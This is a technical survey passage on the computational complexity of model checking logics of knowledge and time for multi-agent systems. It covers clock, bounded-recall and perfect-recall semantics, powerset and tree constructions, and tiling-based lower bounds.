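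Their proof uses cycles like those above to encode quantified Boolean formulas. Each variable has its own cycle, and the state that is possible on that cycle at time $m$ determines whether the variable is true at that time. If the cycle lengths have no common factors, every combination of truth values occurs at some time, so a temporal operator that searches all times also searches all combinations. An agent that observes nothing but knows the time considers one state on each cycle possible, so its knowledge covers the entire combination. To handle alternating quantifiers, they choose the lengths so that the inner variables take all combinations of values before the outer ones change, as a minute hand goes all the way round while the hour hand moves one place. The formula uses $U$ to limit an inner search to the time before the next outer change.

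Huang and van der Meyden applied the same construction to CTLK. Every state in the construction has exactly one successor, so a CTL formula with an $A$ before each temporal operator means the same as the LTL formula without the $A$s. They concluded that CTLK under clk is PSPACE-complete and announced this in 2010. The result was surprising because, without knowledge operators, CTL is much easier to model check than LTL. Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano repeated the result in their conference paper *The Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2019).

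*On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time*, the extended journal version of 2024, withdraws the claim. It reports that the 2010 proof establishes hardness only for each level of the polynomial hierarchy, and that van der Meyden confirmed this in private. The size of the construction probably explains the error. For a Boolean formula $\Phi$ with $k$ blocks of quantifiers, the model has on the order of $|\Phi|^{2k+1}$ states. This is polynomial for any fixed $k$, but a proof of PSPACE-hardness must cover formulas with any number of blocks, for which the model can be exponentially large.

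The exact complexity of CTLK under clk is therefore open. The problem is in PSPACE, and it is not in any level of the polynomial hierarchy unless the hierarchy collapses to that level. The results for LTLK and CTL\*K still hold because their PSPACE-hardness comes from LTL.

Restricting CTLK to the temporal operators $EX$ and $EF$ makes the problem easier. The fragment can still express $AX$ and $AG$ by negation, so it includes useful requirements such as $AG(p \rightarrow K_1 p)$. Huang and van der Meyden place the problem in $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}}$, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a subroutine for NP problems (those whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time). This class is within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. They also prove a lower bound of $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}[\log]}$, which allows only a logarithmic number of calls to the subroutine,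 and leave open which bound is exact.

Their algorithm for this fragment describes the possible times for each state instead of computing the possible states for each time. In the three-state model, $u$ can occur at all times, $v$ at even times and $w$ at odd times. In general, the times at which a state can occur form a union of at most polynomially many arithmetic progressions with small first terms and differences. For each state and subformula, the algorithm then writes an arithmetic condition that describes when the subformula is true in that state.

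| Language | obs | clk | clk, model fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTLK with only $EX$ and $EF$ | PTIME-complete | $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}[\log]}$-hard, in $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}}$ | logarithmic memory |
| CTLK | PTIME-complete | hard for every level of the hierarchy, in PSPACE | logarithmic memory |
| LTLK | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL\*K | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

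The last column covers the case where only the formula grows. For CTLK, the product is then a fixed structure, though it may be large, and the labelling algorithm runs on it as it would for CTL.

Checking what agents know after exactly $d$ steps avoids most of the difficulty, because it only requires computing $P_d$ and evaluating the knowledge operators on that set. In the lamp model, the formula $K_1 p \vee K_1 \neg p$ is true in both states of $P_1 = \{a_1,b_1\}$ and in neither state of $P_2 = \{a_2,b_2\}$, so after one step agent 1 knows whether there was a fault, but after two steps it does not. The clock view is used in practice despite its worst-case complexity. For example, *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) applies it with the model checker MCK.

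### Agents with a finite memory

If an agent has a finite memory, we can store its contents in the model state and let the agent observe them. The observational algorithm then applies unchanged. Suppose agent 1 has one bit, which it sets when it sees a red lamp. At time 2, the bit is 1 in state $a_2$ and 0 in state $b_2$, so agent 1 can now tell these states apart. The requirement $G(p \rightarrow K_1 p)$, which fails under obs and clk, holds in the extended model.

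The new model has a state for each combination of an old state and the contents of all the agents' memories. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* notes that the new model's size is polynomial in the sizes of the old model and the memories, but exponential in the number of agents. Finite memory therefore does not change the complexity when the number of agents is fixed. If each agent instead remembers its last $n$ observations, the new model's size grows exponentially with $n$.

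A window is also less effective than well-chosen memory. In the lamp example, the red lamp eventually drops out of any finite window, after which agent 1 sees only green and no longer knows about the fault. So $G(p \rightarrow K_1 p)$ fails for every window size, though one suitable bit of memory is enough to satisfy it. With a window, however, nobody has to work out in advance what the agent should remember.

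*Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic under Bounded Recall* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Yu, 2020) studies windows as an approximation of perfect recall. With window $k$, an agent has its current observation and the $k$ before it, so window 0 is obs. The agents' behaviour and the atomic facts can depend on the window too. For models given as programs, model checking CTLK without common knowledge is PSPACE-complete if the window size is fixed, and in EXPTIME (exponential time) if the size is part of the input.

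They prove that certain positive answers carry over to perfect recall. The result applies to formulas that combine atomic facts with "and", "or", $EX$, $EG$, $E(\dots U \dots)$ and knowledge operators, without negation. If such a formula holds with window $k$, it holds with every larger window and under perfect recall, provided that atomic facts never become false when a history gets longer. The theorem does not cover requirements on all runs or secrecy requirements, which need a negation before the knowledge operator. A negative answer may change with a larger window.

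Belardinelli and colleagues built the method into MCMAS and tested it on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. In their first example, a sender transmits random numbers between 1 and $N$ over an unreliable channel, and the receiver sends an acknowledgement only after $N$ different numbers in $N$ consecutive steps. They checked that whenever the receiver has seen all the numbers, the sender may still get an acknowledgement. The times are in seconds, first for building the model and then for checking the formula:

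| Window | Reachable states, $N=3$ | Time, $N=3$ | Reachable states, $N=4$ | Time, $N=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.004 + 0.001 | 30 | 0.005 + 0.001 |
| 1 | 51 | 0.031 + 0.002 | 63 | 0.123 + 0.004 |
| 2 | 123 | 0.277 + 0.065 | 153 | 66.8 + 187.1 |
| 3 | 267 | 10.4 + 66.4 | 333 | 114.8 + 37.4 |
| 4 | 555 | 503.6 + 163.5 | not known | not built after 5,000 |

The formula is meaningful only if the window is at least $N$, because a shorter one cannot record that the receiver has seen all the numbers. The only meaningful test in the table for $N=4$ therefore did not finish.

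The tool handled the other example much more easily, although its models were far larger. Trains share a tunnel that admits one at a time, and a train that has waited for three steps gives up. With ten trains, widening the window from 0 to 3 increased the number of reachable states from 3,840 to 1.93 billion, but the tool built the model in only 13 seconds and checked the formula in less than one. The number of reachable states is therefore a poor guide to the running time. Belardinelli and colleagues conclude that the method is manageable on some key benchmarks for recall sizes up to around 10, but the largest window in their published measurements is 4.

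## Checking agents that remember everything they have observed

We can store a finite memory in the model state, but an agent with perfect recall may have infinitely many local states, and storing them all can make the model infinite. We also can't label the original states with what an agent knows, because a state no longer determines this. For example, in the lamp machine with the silent-fault state $d_1$, the runs $r_A$ and $r_C$ both reach $a_2$, but under synchronous perfect recall (spr) agent 1 knows $p$ there on $r_A$ and not on $r_C$, so $K_1 p$ has no single truth value at $a_2$.

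An algorithm can discard most of what the agent remembers, because the states the agent will consider possible after the next step depend only on the states it considers possible now and its next observation. A finite model has only finitely many sets of states, so we can add such a set to the model state and the model stays finite.

### Information sets

The information set of agent $i$ after a history $\tau$ contains the states that the system may be in, as far as the agent can tell:

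$$J_i(\tau) = \{\, t \mid \text{some history that agent } i \text{ cannot tell from } \tau \text{ ends in } t \,\}.$$

To keep the definitions short, suppose that there is one initial state $s_0$ and no fairness condition. (With several initial states, the first information set contains those that match the agent's first observation. With fairness conditions, we first delete the states from which no fair path starts.)

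Under spr, the first information set is $\{s_0\}$. When the system moves to a state $s$, the agent takes all successors of the states in its old set and keeps those that match its new observation:

$$\mathit{Up}^{\mathrm{spr}}(J, s) = \{\, t \mid t' \rightarrow t \text{ for some } t' \in J, \text{ and } O_i(t) = O_i(s) \,\}.$$

This gives the right set because two histories look the same to the agent exactly when they looked the same one step earlier and their last states have the same observation. In the machine with the silent fault, agent 1 has these information sets:

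| Time | Red lamp ($r_A$) | No fault ($r_B$) | Silent fault ($r_C$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\{s_0\}$ | $\{s_0\}$ | $\{s_0\}$ |
| 1 | $\{a_1\}$ | $\{b_1, d_1\}$ | $\{b_1, d_1\}$ |
| 2 and later | $\{a_2\}$ | $\{a_2, b_2\}$ | $\{a_2, b_2\}$ |

At time 2 the lamp is green on all three runs, and the information set still records whether the lamp was red, which is the only useful thing agent 1 remembers.

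Asynchronous perfect recall (apr) needs a different update, because the system can take steps that the agent does not notice. Call a transition unseen by agent $i$ if the agent's observation is the same before and after it. For a set $J$, let $\mathit{Close}_i(J)$ contain $J$ and everything that unseen steps can reach from it. The update is

$$\mathit{Up}^{\mathrm{apr}}(J, s) = \begin{cases} J & \text{if the observation has not changed,} \\ \mathit{Close}_i(\mathit{Up}^{\mathrm{spr}}(J,s)) & \text{if it has.} \end{cases}$$

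If the observation has not changed, the agent's set stays the same. If the observation has changed, the system has just made a step the agent could see, and any number of unseen steps may follow.

The first information set must also allow for unseen steps, so it is $\mathit{Close}_i(\{s_0\})$. In the original lamp example, which has no silent fault, this is $\{s_0, b_1\}$ for agent 1 and $\{s_0, a_1, b_1\}$ for agent 2. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* starts its construction with $\{s_0\}$ under both views, which is a slip for apr. On the run $r_B$, agent 1 would keep the set $\{s_0\}$ at time 1, although the machine is then in $b_1$. At time 2 the lamp is green, but $s_0$ has no green successor, so the set would become empty and agent 1 would "know" every formula, including $p \wedge \neg p$. Starting with $\{s_0, b_1\}$ gives the correct set at time 2, $\{b_2\}$.

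### The powerset model

Each state of the powerset model $\widehat{M}$ is a tuple $(s, J_1, \dots, J_n)$ containing the current state $s$ of $M$ and each agent's information set $J_i$. The initial state contains $s_0$ and the agents' first information sets. When $M$ moves from $s$ to $s'$, $\widehat{M}$ replaces $s$ with $s'$ and updates every $J_i$. The same facts are true in $(s, J_1, \dots, J_n)$ as in $s$. John Reif used such a construction in 1984 to remove imperfect information from two-player games.

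The original lamp model has five states and two agents, so there are $5 \cdot 2^5 \cdot 2^5 = 5 \cdot 2^{10} = 5{,}120$ possible combinations. Under spr, the system can reach only five of them:

| Current state | $J_1$ | $J_2$ | $K_1 p$ | $K_2 q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | $\{s_0\}$ | $\{s_0\}$ | false | false |
| $a_1$ | $\{a_1\}$ | $\{a_1, b_1\}$ | true | true |
| $b_1$ | $\{b_1\}$ | $\{a_1, b_1\}$ | false | true |
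| $a_2$ | $\{a_2\}$ | $\{a_2, b_2\}$ | true | true |
| $b_2$ | $\{b_2\}$ | $\{a_2, b_2\}$ | false | true |

Agent 1 knows $p$ exactly when $p$ is true in every state in $J_1$. The product for the clock view needed only one set because all agents had the same information about which states can occur at a given time. Agents with perfect recall have seen different things, so each needs its own set.

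### What the powerset model can and cannot tell us

The alternation depth of a formula determines whether the powerset model is enough. It is the largest number of knowledge operators on any branch of the formula, counting successive operators of the same agent as one, even if a negation or temporal operator separates them. $K_1 \neg K_1 p$ and $K_1 F K_1 p$ have depth 1, and so does $K_1 p \wedge K_2 p$, because neither operator is inside the other. $K_2 K_1 p$ has depth 2 and $K_1 K_2 K_1 p$ has depth 3.

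If the depth is at most 1, the truth of $K_i\psi$ after a history depends only on the powerset state that the history leads to. The proof in *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* goes by induction on the formula, and two cases matter:

- **Path quantifiers:** The updates leave no choice, so each run that continues the history corresponds to exactly one path from the current powerset state. $A$ and $E$ therefore range over the right futures.
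- **Knowledge:** $K_i\psi$ is true if $\psi$ is true after every history that agent $i$ cannot tell from the actual one. These histories end in the states of $J_i$, and after each of them agent $i$ has the same information set $J_i$. The other agents' sets may differ, but $\psi$ does not mention their knowledge. So it is enough to evaluate $\psi$ for each $t \in J_i$, with $t$ as the current state and $J_i$ as agent $i$'s set.

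The second case also covers $K_1 F K_1 p$, where time passes between the two $K_1$ operators. Agent 1's later information sets depend only on its present set and its later observations, so the algorithm can compute them along each path.

The argument breaks down for $K_2 K_1 p$. To see why, suppose that agent 2 receives a report at time 1 about what has happened, and that some reports are more precise than others. The machine now has four possible states at time 1:

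| State at time 1 | Lamp, seen by agent 1 | Report, seen by agent 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | red | "fault, lamp red" | $a_2$ |
| $a'_1$ | red | "fault" | $a_2$ |
| $d_1$ | dark | "fault" | $a_2$ |
| $b_1$ | dark | "no fault" | $b_2$ |

Under spr, the histories $s_0 a_1 a_2$ and $s_0 a'_1 a_2$ lead to the same powerset state, $(a_2, \{a_2\}, \{a_2\})$. In both, agent 1 has seen a red lamp and agent 2 has read that there was a fault, so both agents know that the machine is in $a_2$. After the first history, agent 2 also knows that the lamp was red, so it knows that agent 1 knows about the fault. After the second, agent 2 cannot rule out that the fault was silent, in which case agent 1 would not know about it. So $K_2 K_1 p$ is true after the first history and false after the second, and an algorithm that uses only the powerset state cannot evaluate the formula correctly after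 both. Agent 2's information set contains the possible states of the machine, but not what agent 1 would know in each case.

### Depth 1 in polynomial memory

Building the whole powerset model, labelling its states and running an ordinary model checker on it would take exponential memory, because the model has up to $|S| \cdot 2^{n|S|}$ states for $n$ agents. With $|S| = 30$ and two agents, that is about $3 \cdot 10^{19}$ states. The algorithm instead generates them one at a time, since storing a single state takes only 65 bits.

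The main task is to decide whether a formula $E\psi$ is true at a given powerset state, meaning that some path from there satisfies $\psi$. (To check an LTLK requirement, we search for a path that violates it.) The algorithm combines the standard polynomial-memory method for LTL with the updates of the information sets:

1. Guess which subformulas of $\psi$ are true now. The guess must include $\psi$ and respect the connectives, so it contains $\neg\chi$ exactly when it does not contain $\chi$.
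2. Check the guesses about facts by looking at the current state. For subformulas that begin with a knowledge operator or a path quantifier, the algorithm calls itself. To check $K_i\chi$, it goes through the states in $J_i$ and tests $\chi$ in each.
3. Guess the next state, compute the new information sets, and guess a new set of true subformulas. The two sets must fit together: $X\chi$ is in the old one exactly when $\chi$ is in the new one, and $\chi\,U\,\theta$ is in the old one exactly when $\theta$ is too, or when $\chi$ is in the old one and $\chi\,U\,\theta$ is in the new one.
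4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. At some point, guess that a loop starts here, and save the current state, the information sets and the set of subformulas.
5. Continue until all three return to their saved values. Accept if, for every saved formula $\chi\,U\,\theta$, $\theta$ was true at some point in the loop.

The sets of guessed subformulas do the work of an automaton for $\psi$, which has up to $2^{|\psi|}$ states. If any path satisfies $\psi$, then one exists that consists of a finite stretch followed by a loop, with both no longer than the number of combinations of a powerset state and an automaton state. This number is at most

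$$|S| \cdot 2^{n|S| + |\psi|},$$

and a counter that goes this high needs only polynomially many bits. The nested calls number at most the length of the formula, and each uses polynomial memory. A general theorem by Walter Savitch allows a deterministic algorithm to replace the guessing at the cost of, roughly, squaring the memory. Model checking formulas of alternation depth 1 is therefore in PSPACE for LTLK, CTLK and CTL\*K, under both spr and apr.

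For example, to check $G(p \rightarrow K_1 p)$ in the machine with the silent fault under spr, the algorithm looks for a path on which $p \wedge \neg K_1 p$ is true at some time. It can guess $s_0$, then $d_1$, then $a_2$ forever. In $d_1$, $p$ is true and agent 1's information set is $\{b_1, d_1\}$, so $K_1 p$ is false. From time 2 on, the state is $a_2$ and the information set is $\{a_2, b_2\}$, so the path ends in a loop of length 1. In general, the loop can be much longer than any loop in the original model, because the information sets can keep changing while the state stays the same.

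In step 5, the guessed subformulas must recur along with the state and the information sets. The published loop check compares only the latter two, so taken literally it accepts some false formulas. For example, once the lamp machine is in $a_2$, it stays there and $p$ remains true. The algorithm could still guess that $XX\neg p$ is true now and that $X\neg p$ is true one step later. By then the state and the information sets have already repeated, so it would close the loop and accept $XX\neg p$ without checking $\neg p$.

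Engelhardt and colleagues had already proved the PSPACE bound for LTLK with a single agent. They treat the points of the interpreted system as the states of an infinite model, which reduces any view to the observational one. They then look for a finite model that simulates the infinite one. They also proved a PSPACE bound for several agents who communicate only by synchronous broadcast, even with nested knowledge and common knowledge. The procedure above doesn't require agents to communicate this way, but it doesn't allow different agents' knowledge operators to be nested.

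Many practical requirements have depth 1, including $G(p \rightarrow K_i p)$ and the secrecy requirement $G\neg K_i s$. Checking them is in the same complexity class as checking LTL, but for LTL the exponential growth comes only from the formula. With perfect recall it probably comes from the model too, since Engelhardt and colleagues show that the problem can be PSPACE-hard even for one fixed formula about one agent. The cycles used earlier for the clock view are an example. An agent that observes nothing learns only the time from its memory, so it goes through the same long series of sets as it does under the clock view.

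### Removing one level of alternation

For a formula of greater depth, we can use the powerset model to remove the innermost level of knowledge:

1. Build the powerset model $\widehat{M}$ in full.
2. Find the largest subformulas of the form $K_i\psi$ that have depth 1. Evaluate each of them in every powerset state, and mark the states where it is true with a new fact.
3. Replace each of these subformulas by its new fact. This reduces the alternation depth by one.
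4. Check the new formula on $\widehat{M}$, again under perfect recall.

The agents observe the same things in the new model $\widehat{M}$ as in $M$. Each history of $M$ corresponds to one history of $\widehat{M}$, and an agent can tell two histories of $M$ apart exactly when it can tell the corresponding histories of $\widehat{M}$ apart. The remaining knowledge operators therefore keep their meaning.

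In the example with the reports, step 2 adds a new fact $k$ to the powerset states where $K_1 p$ is true, and $K_2 K_1 p$ becomes $K_2 k$. Agent 2's information sets now contain powerset states instead of machine states. After $s_0 a_1 a_2$, agent 2 considers only $(a_2, \{a_2\}, \{a_2\})$ possible, where $k$ is true. After $s_0 a'_1 a_2$, it also considers $(a_2, \{a_2, b_2\}, \{a_2\})$ possible, where agent 1 has seen a dark lamp and $k$ is false. The new model therefore separates the two histories that the first powerset model merged.

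Each round makes the model exponentially larger. For a formula of depth $k$, we perform $k-1$ rounds and then use the polynomial-memory procedure on what is left:

| Example | Alternation depth | Rounds | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1 F K_1 p$ | 1 | 0 | PSPACE |
| $K_2 K_1 p$ | 2 | 1 | EXPSPACE |
| $K_1 K_2 K_1 p$ | 3 | 2 | 2-EXPSPACE |
| any formula | $k \geq 1$ | $k-1$ | $(k-1)$-EXPSPACE |

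One more round would remove the last knowledge operators and leave an ordinary temporal formula, but writing down the full model would add another exponential blowup. The algorithm avoids this by generating the last powerset model piece by piece.

The lamp model has only 5 states, but its powerset model has up to 5,120, and a second round gives up to $5{,}120 \cdot 2^{10{,}240}$, a number with 3,087 digits. Only five of these states are reachable under spr, as in the first round. The bound is for the worst case, and a program that builds only the reachable states may need far fewer. But *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* also proves matching lower bounds, so no algorithm can do fundamentally better on all inputs.

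### Chain logic and trees of nested knowledge

Van der Meyden and Shilov first proved the problem decidable in 1999 by translating it into another logic already known to be decidable. *Combining Knowledge and Fixpoints* (Shilov and Garanina, 2002) gives such a translation, into chain logic, for CTLK under spr. Chain logic is interpreted here over an infinite tree whose nodes are all finite sequences of states, so every history of the system is a node. It has variables for single nodes and for chains, which are sets of nodes that all lie on one branch. It can express that one node is a prefix of another and, with an additional predicate, that two nodes have the same length.

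This is enough to define indistinguishability under spr. Two histories look the same to an agent if they have the same length and their prefixes of equal length end in states with the same observation. $K_i\varphi$ then means that $\varphi$ holds at every node that looks the same to agent $i$ as the present one. Wolfgang Thomas had proved in 1992 that an algorithm can decide whether any sentence of this logic is true. The logic becomes undecidable if its variables can stand for arbitrary sets of nodes instead of only chains.

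The translation proves decidability but gives a poor estimate of the complexity. Shilov and Garanina's bound is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the total size of the input, so it makes a long formula with a single knowledge operator look far harder to check than it is.

The 1999 study also developed a more precise method, which stores what agents know about one another in trees. In Shilov and Garanina's version, a 0-tree is a state of the model, and a $(k+1)$-tree is a tuple

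$$(s, U_1, \dots, U_n),$$

where $s$ is the current state and $U_i$ is the nonempty set of $k$-trees that agent $i$ considers possible. A 1-tree has the form of a powerset state, since each $U_i$ is a set of model states. In a 2-tree, $U_2$ contains 1-trees, which record both the possible states and what each agent would know in them. After $s_0 a_1 a_2$ in the example with the reports, agent 2 considers one 1-tree possible, and after $s_0 a'_1 a_2$ it considers two.

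When the system takes a step, an algorithm can compute the new tree from the old one and the new state. For each agent $i$, it updates each tree in $U_i$ in every way that matches the agent's new observation. At the lowest level, this is the synchronous update of an information set.

Shilov and Garanina also count the trees. With $d$ states and $n$ agents, the number $C_k$ of $k$-trees satisfies

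$$C_0 = d, \qquad C_{k+1} \leq d \cdot 2^{n C_k}.$$

For the lamp model this gives at most 5,120 1-trees, as before, and at most $5 \cdot 2^{10{,}240}$ 2-trees. Common knowledge involves every level at once, so no finite height is enough for it, and adding it makes the problem undecidable.

For LTLK, van der Meyden and Shilov used an automaton that reads infinite sequences of these trees, with one tree for each moment of a run. According to Engelhardt and colleagues, the method needs memory polynomial in a tower of exponentials whose height is the nesting depth of the knowledge operators. For $G(p \rightarrow K_1 p)$, it needs exponential memory, while the newer procedure needs only polynomial memory.

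For CTLK, Shilov and Garanina treat the trees as the states of a finite model and label them with the ordinary CTL algorithm. A temporal step leads from one $k$-tree to another. The operator $K_i$ becomes a second kind of step, from a tree to the smaller trees in its set $U_i$, so each knowledge operator uses up one level of the tree. Apart from a constant factor, their time bound is

$$|\varphi| \cdot C_k \cdot C_{k-1}^2$$

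for a formula $\varphi$ of nesting depth $k \geq 1$, with $C_k$ and $C_{k-1}$ replaced by their upper estimates. The time is linear in the length of the formula, and the tower depends only on the number of states, the number of agents and the nesting depth.

Nesting depth counts every knowledge operator along a branch, including repeated operators of the same agent. The formula $K_1\,EX\,K_2(q \wedge K_2 r)$ has nesting depth 3 but alternation depth 2. Earlier trees for formulas without time merged such repetitions, but Shilov and Garanina kept them separate because temporal operators can come between two operators of the same agent, which then apply to different moments. However, an algorithm can handle this case without an extra level if it keeps updating the agent's information set along the path, as it can for $K_1 F K_1 p$.

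### Direct algorithms and the improved bounds

Shilov, Garanina and Choe (2006) replaced the translation into chain logic with a direct algorithm for CTL with knowledge under spr, called "update+abstraction". They bound its running time in terms of the number of agents, the number of states, the knowledge depth and the formula size. After a toy experiment, they hoped the algorithm could be useful in practice, but the experiment is weak evidence for larger systems. Dima's algorithm in *Revisiting satisfiability and model-checking for CTLK with synchrony and perfect recall* also avoids the translation, and adapts the classical CTL algorithm to handle knowledge operators.

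Cohen and Lomuscio write in *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall* that the existing algorithms all apply one subset construction for every nesting level of knowledge. They estimate that two levels over a five-state system require a model with at least $2^{2^5}$ states, or about 4.3 billion, if the algorithm builds it in full. Their own method avoids some of these constructions for formulas about the past.

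The 2019 conference paper *The Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* lists the best upper bounds then known for a fixed alternation depth $k \geq 1$. Here $k$-EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in time bounded by a tower of $k$ exponentials.

| Language | Earlier upper bound | Views covered | Bound of 2019 and 2024, for spr and apr |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTLK | $k$-EXPSPACE | spr | $(k-1)$-EXPSPACE |
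| CTLK | $(k-1)$-EXPSPACE | spr, apr | $(k-1)$-EXPSPACE |
| CTL\*K | $k$-EXPTIME | spr, apr | $(k-1)$-EXPSPACE |

Alur, Černý and Chaudhuri had already reached the bound for CTLK in 2007, for a variant of the language, and they too built the powerset model piece by piece. The 2019 paper extended this technique to LTLK and CTL\*K by combining it with the polynomial-memory method for LTL, and the 2024 version gives the full proofs.

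The improvement for LTLK is smaller than it appears in the table. LTLK is part of CTL\*K, so the earlier $k$-EXPTIME bound for CTL\*K already applied to it, and that bound is at least as good as $k$-EXPSPACE. The new bound, $(k-1)$-EXPSPACE, is at least as good as $k$-EXPTIME, because an algorithm with $(k-1)$-fold exponential memory never needs more than $k$-fold exponential time. For depth 1, the bound improves from exponential time to polynomial memory.

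## Lower bounds, undecidability and agents that do not learn

The complexity of the model-checking procedure for perfect recall grows by one exponential with each additional level of alternation. To show that no better algorithm exists, we take a problem known to need this much memory and translate it into model checking, using little computation for the translation. A model checker that used much less memory could then solve the original problem with less memory than it needs, which is impossible.

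Shilov and Garanina give an early proof of this kind, based on a decidable but non-elementary logic of natural numbers and finite sets. In outline, a run encodes the values of all the variables, and each variable $Z$ has an agent that sees everything except $Z$. This agent considers possible every history that differs from the actual one only in $Z$, so $K_Z\psi$ means "$\psi$ holds for every value of $Z$". Nested quantifiers become nested knowledge operators. Two agents are enough if the run stores every variable twice and each agent sees one copy.

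The translated formula grows with the number of quantifiers, so the proof does not show whether model checking is also hard for short formulas, or how many exponentials each alternation adds to the complexity. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* answers both questions using a tiling problem.

### Tiling a grid with very long rows

A domino type is a square with a colour on each edge. Given a finite set of types and a number $n$, the problem is to fill a grid that can have any number of rows, each with $\mathit{Tower}(n,k)$ cells. Here $\mathit{Tower}(n,k)$ is the tower of exponentials of height $k$ for $n$, with $\mathit{Tower}(n,0) = n$. Horizontally and vertically neighbouring cells must have the same colour on their shared edge. The first cell must contain a given starting type, and the last row must contain a given accepting type.

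Deciding whether such a tiling exists is $k$-EXPSPACE-complete. A row can represent the whole memory of a computer at one moment, and the colours can force each row to follow from the one below it by one step of computation. The row length then corresponds to the amount of memory, and the number of rows to the running time.

### Writing a tiling as a run

A run lists the cells row by row. A small model can check that neighbours within a row match, because its state only has to record one domino type. But the cell above comes a whole row later, and the model has too few states to count that far.

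Each cell therefore carries its address, which is its column number in binary. For $k = 1$ the address has $n$ bits, and the model can count to $n$. For $k = 2$ it has $2^n$ bits, which is again too many to count, so each bit carries its own address. Each further level adds another layer of addresses.

For example, take cell 14 in a row of 16 cells ($n = 2$, $k = 2$). With the least significant bit first, 14 is 0111 in binary. The run writes the cell's domino type, followed by these four bits and their positions:

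| | First bit | Second bit | Third bit | Fourth bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Position as written in the run | 00 | 10 | 01 | 11 |

A cell takes 13 steps of the run and a row takes 209. For $k = 3$, a row takes 13,697,025 steps. For fixed $k$, however, the model's number of states is only polynomial in $n$ and the number of domino types. The model can be this small because it generates every sequence of roughly the right form, including those with skipped or repeated addresses, and the formula has to pick out the correct ones.

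### Comparing distant cells with two agents

Both agents see the cells and their addresses. On some runs the model also places marks, and the agents have different blind spots: agent 1 sees only marks of type 1, and agent 2 sees only marks of type 2. After placing its marks, the model sets some facts that neither agent observes. For $k = 1$, two kinds of marked run are enough to compare cells in the same column:

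- A column run puts a type-1 mark on one cell and another on a cell in the next row. Afterwards $\mathit{col}$ is true, and $\mathit{good}$ is true if the upper edge of the first cell has the same colour as the lower edge of the second.
- An address run puts type-1 marks on two cells, and type-2 marks on one address bit in each, at the same position. Afterwards $\mathit{eq}$ is true, and $\mathit{good}$ is true if the two bits have the same value.

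Each marked run makes a single comparison, so the model needs very little memory. The knowledge operators combine these comparisons. Agent 1 sees which cells have marks but not which bits do, so $K_1(\mathit{eq} \rightarrow \mathit{good})$ covers every bit position. The formula is true exactly when the two marked cells have the same address. This also works on a column run, because agent 1 cannot rule out being on an address run with the same two cells marked.

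Agent 2 does not see type-1 marks, so its knowledge covers every choice of two cells in adjacent rows. The formula

$$K_2\big((\mathit{col} \wedge K_1(\mathit{eq} \rightarrow \mathit{good})) \rightarrow \mathit{good}\big)$$

therefore means that any two cells in adjacent rows with the same address have matching colours.

For $k = 2$, we can compare two address bits only if they have the same position, and checking this requires comparing two shorter addresses. This comparison needs another knowledge operator, with the roles of the two types of mark swapped. Each further level adds another alternation between the agents, so the formula has alternation depth $k+1$.

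Similar formulas check that addresses increase by one from cell to cell, so each row has the right length. The complete formula requires some unmarked run to pass all these tests until it reaches an accepting end. It is true exactly when a tiling exists.

### What the theorem implies

For every $k \geq 0$, model checking formulas of alternation depth $k+1$ is thus $k$-EXPSPACE-hard under synchronous perfect recall (spr). The same holds under asynchronous perfect recall (apr). To show this, we add a bit to the model that flips at every step and is visible to both agents. Consecutive observations then always differ, so merging repeated observations changes nothing. The bounds match the known algorithms, so the problem is $(k-1)$-EXPSPACE-complete at depth $k \geq 1$. This holds for LTLK, CTLK and CTL\*K, as *The Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* announced in 2019.

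The lower bound needs only two agents, and the formula depends only on $k$. The domino types and $n$ affect only the model, so the problem stays hard even when formulas are kept short. For plain LTL, by contrast, checking a fixed formula takes time linear in the size of the model. Under perfect recall, there is a formula of depth 2 for which the memory needed grows exponentially with the number of states.

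Not every formula of depth 2 is hard, however. Under spr, $G K_2 K_1 p$ fails exactly when there are three histories of equal length such that agent 2 cannot tell the first from the second, agent 1 cannot tell the second from the third, and $p$ is false at the end of the third. An algorithm can look for them by advancing three copies of the model in lockstep. For a model with 1,000 states, it has to check at most a billion triples of states, whereas there are $2^{1000}$ possible information sets.

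This shortcut does not work for the tiling formula, where $K_1$ occurs in the condition of an implication and therefore under a negation. Refuting that formula requires a column run on which the two addresses agree, and this involves all the address runs that agent 1 considers possible. Cohen and Lomuscio's upper bound for a logic of knowledge and past time under spr also depends on the form of the formula. It is polynomial in the size of the system for positive specifications and exponential for negative ones, however deeply the knowledge operators are nested.

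### Common knowledge and the halting problem

The truth of $C_G\,p$ depends on chains of indistinguishable histories of every length, so no fixed number of copies is enough to check it. With at least two agents, such chains can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite set of states and a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one cell at a time.

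The following is a slightly simplified version of Shilov and Garanina's construction. A history describes a tape, with one cell for each time step and an end marker that both agents see. Some histories describe the tape at one moment, and others describe a single step of the machine. Suppose that the machine is in state $u$ and reads $x$, and that its program tells it to write $y$, move right and go into state $v$:

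| History | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape before the step | $x$, head in state $u$ | $z$ | $z$ | end |
| The step | $x$ becomes $y$, head leaves | $z$, head arrives in state $v$ | $z$ | end |
| Tape after the step | $y$ | $z$, head in state $v$ | $z$ | end |

In a history that describes a step of the machine, agent 1 observes only the tape before the step and agent 2 only the tape after it. So agent 1 cannot tell the first history in the table from the second, and agent 2 cannot tell the second from the third. A chain that alternates between the two agents can follow the machine's computation step by step. A finite model can generate all these histories because a step changes only neighbouring cells.

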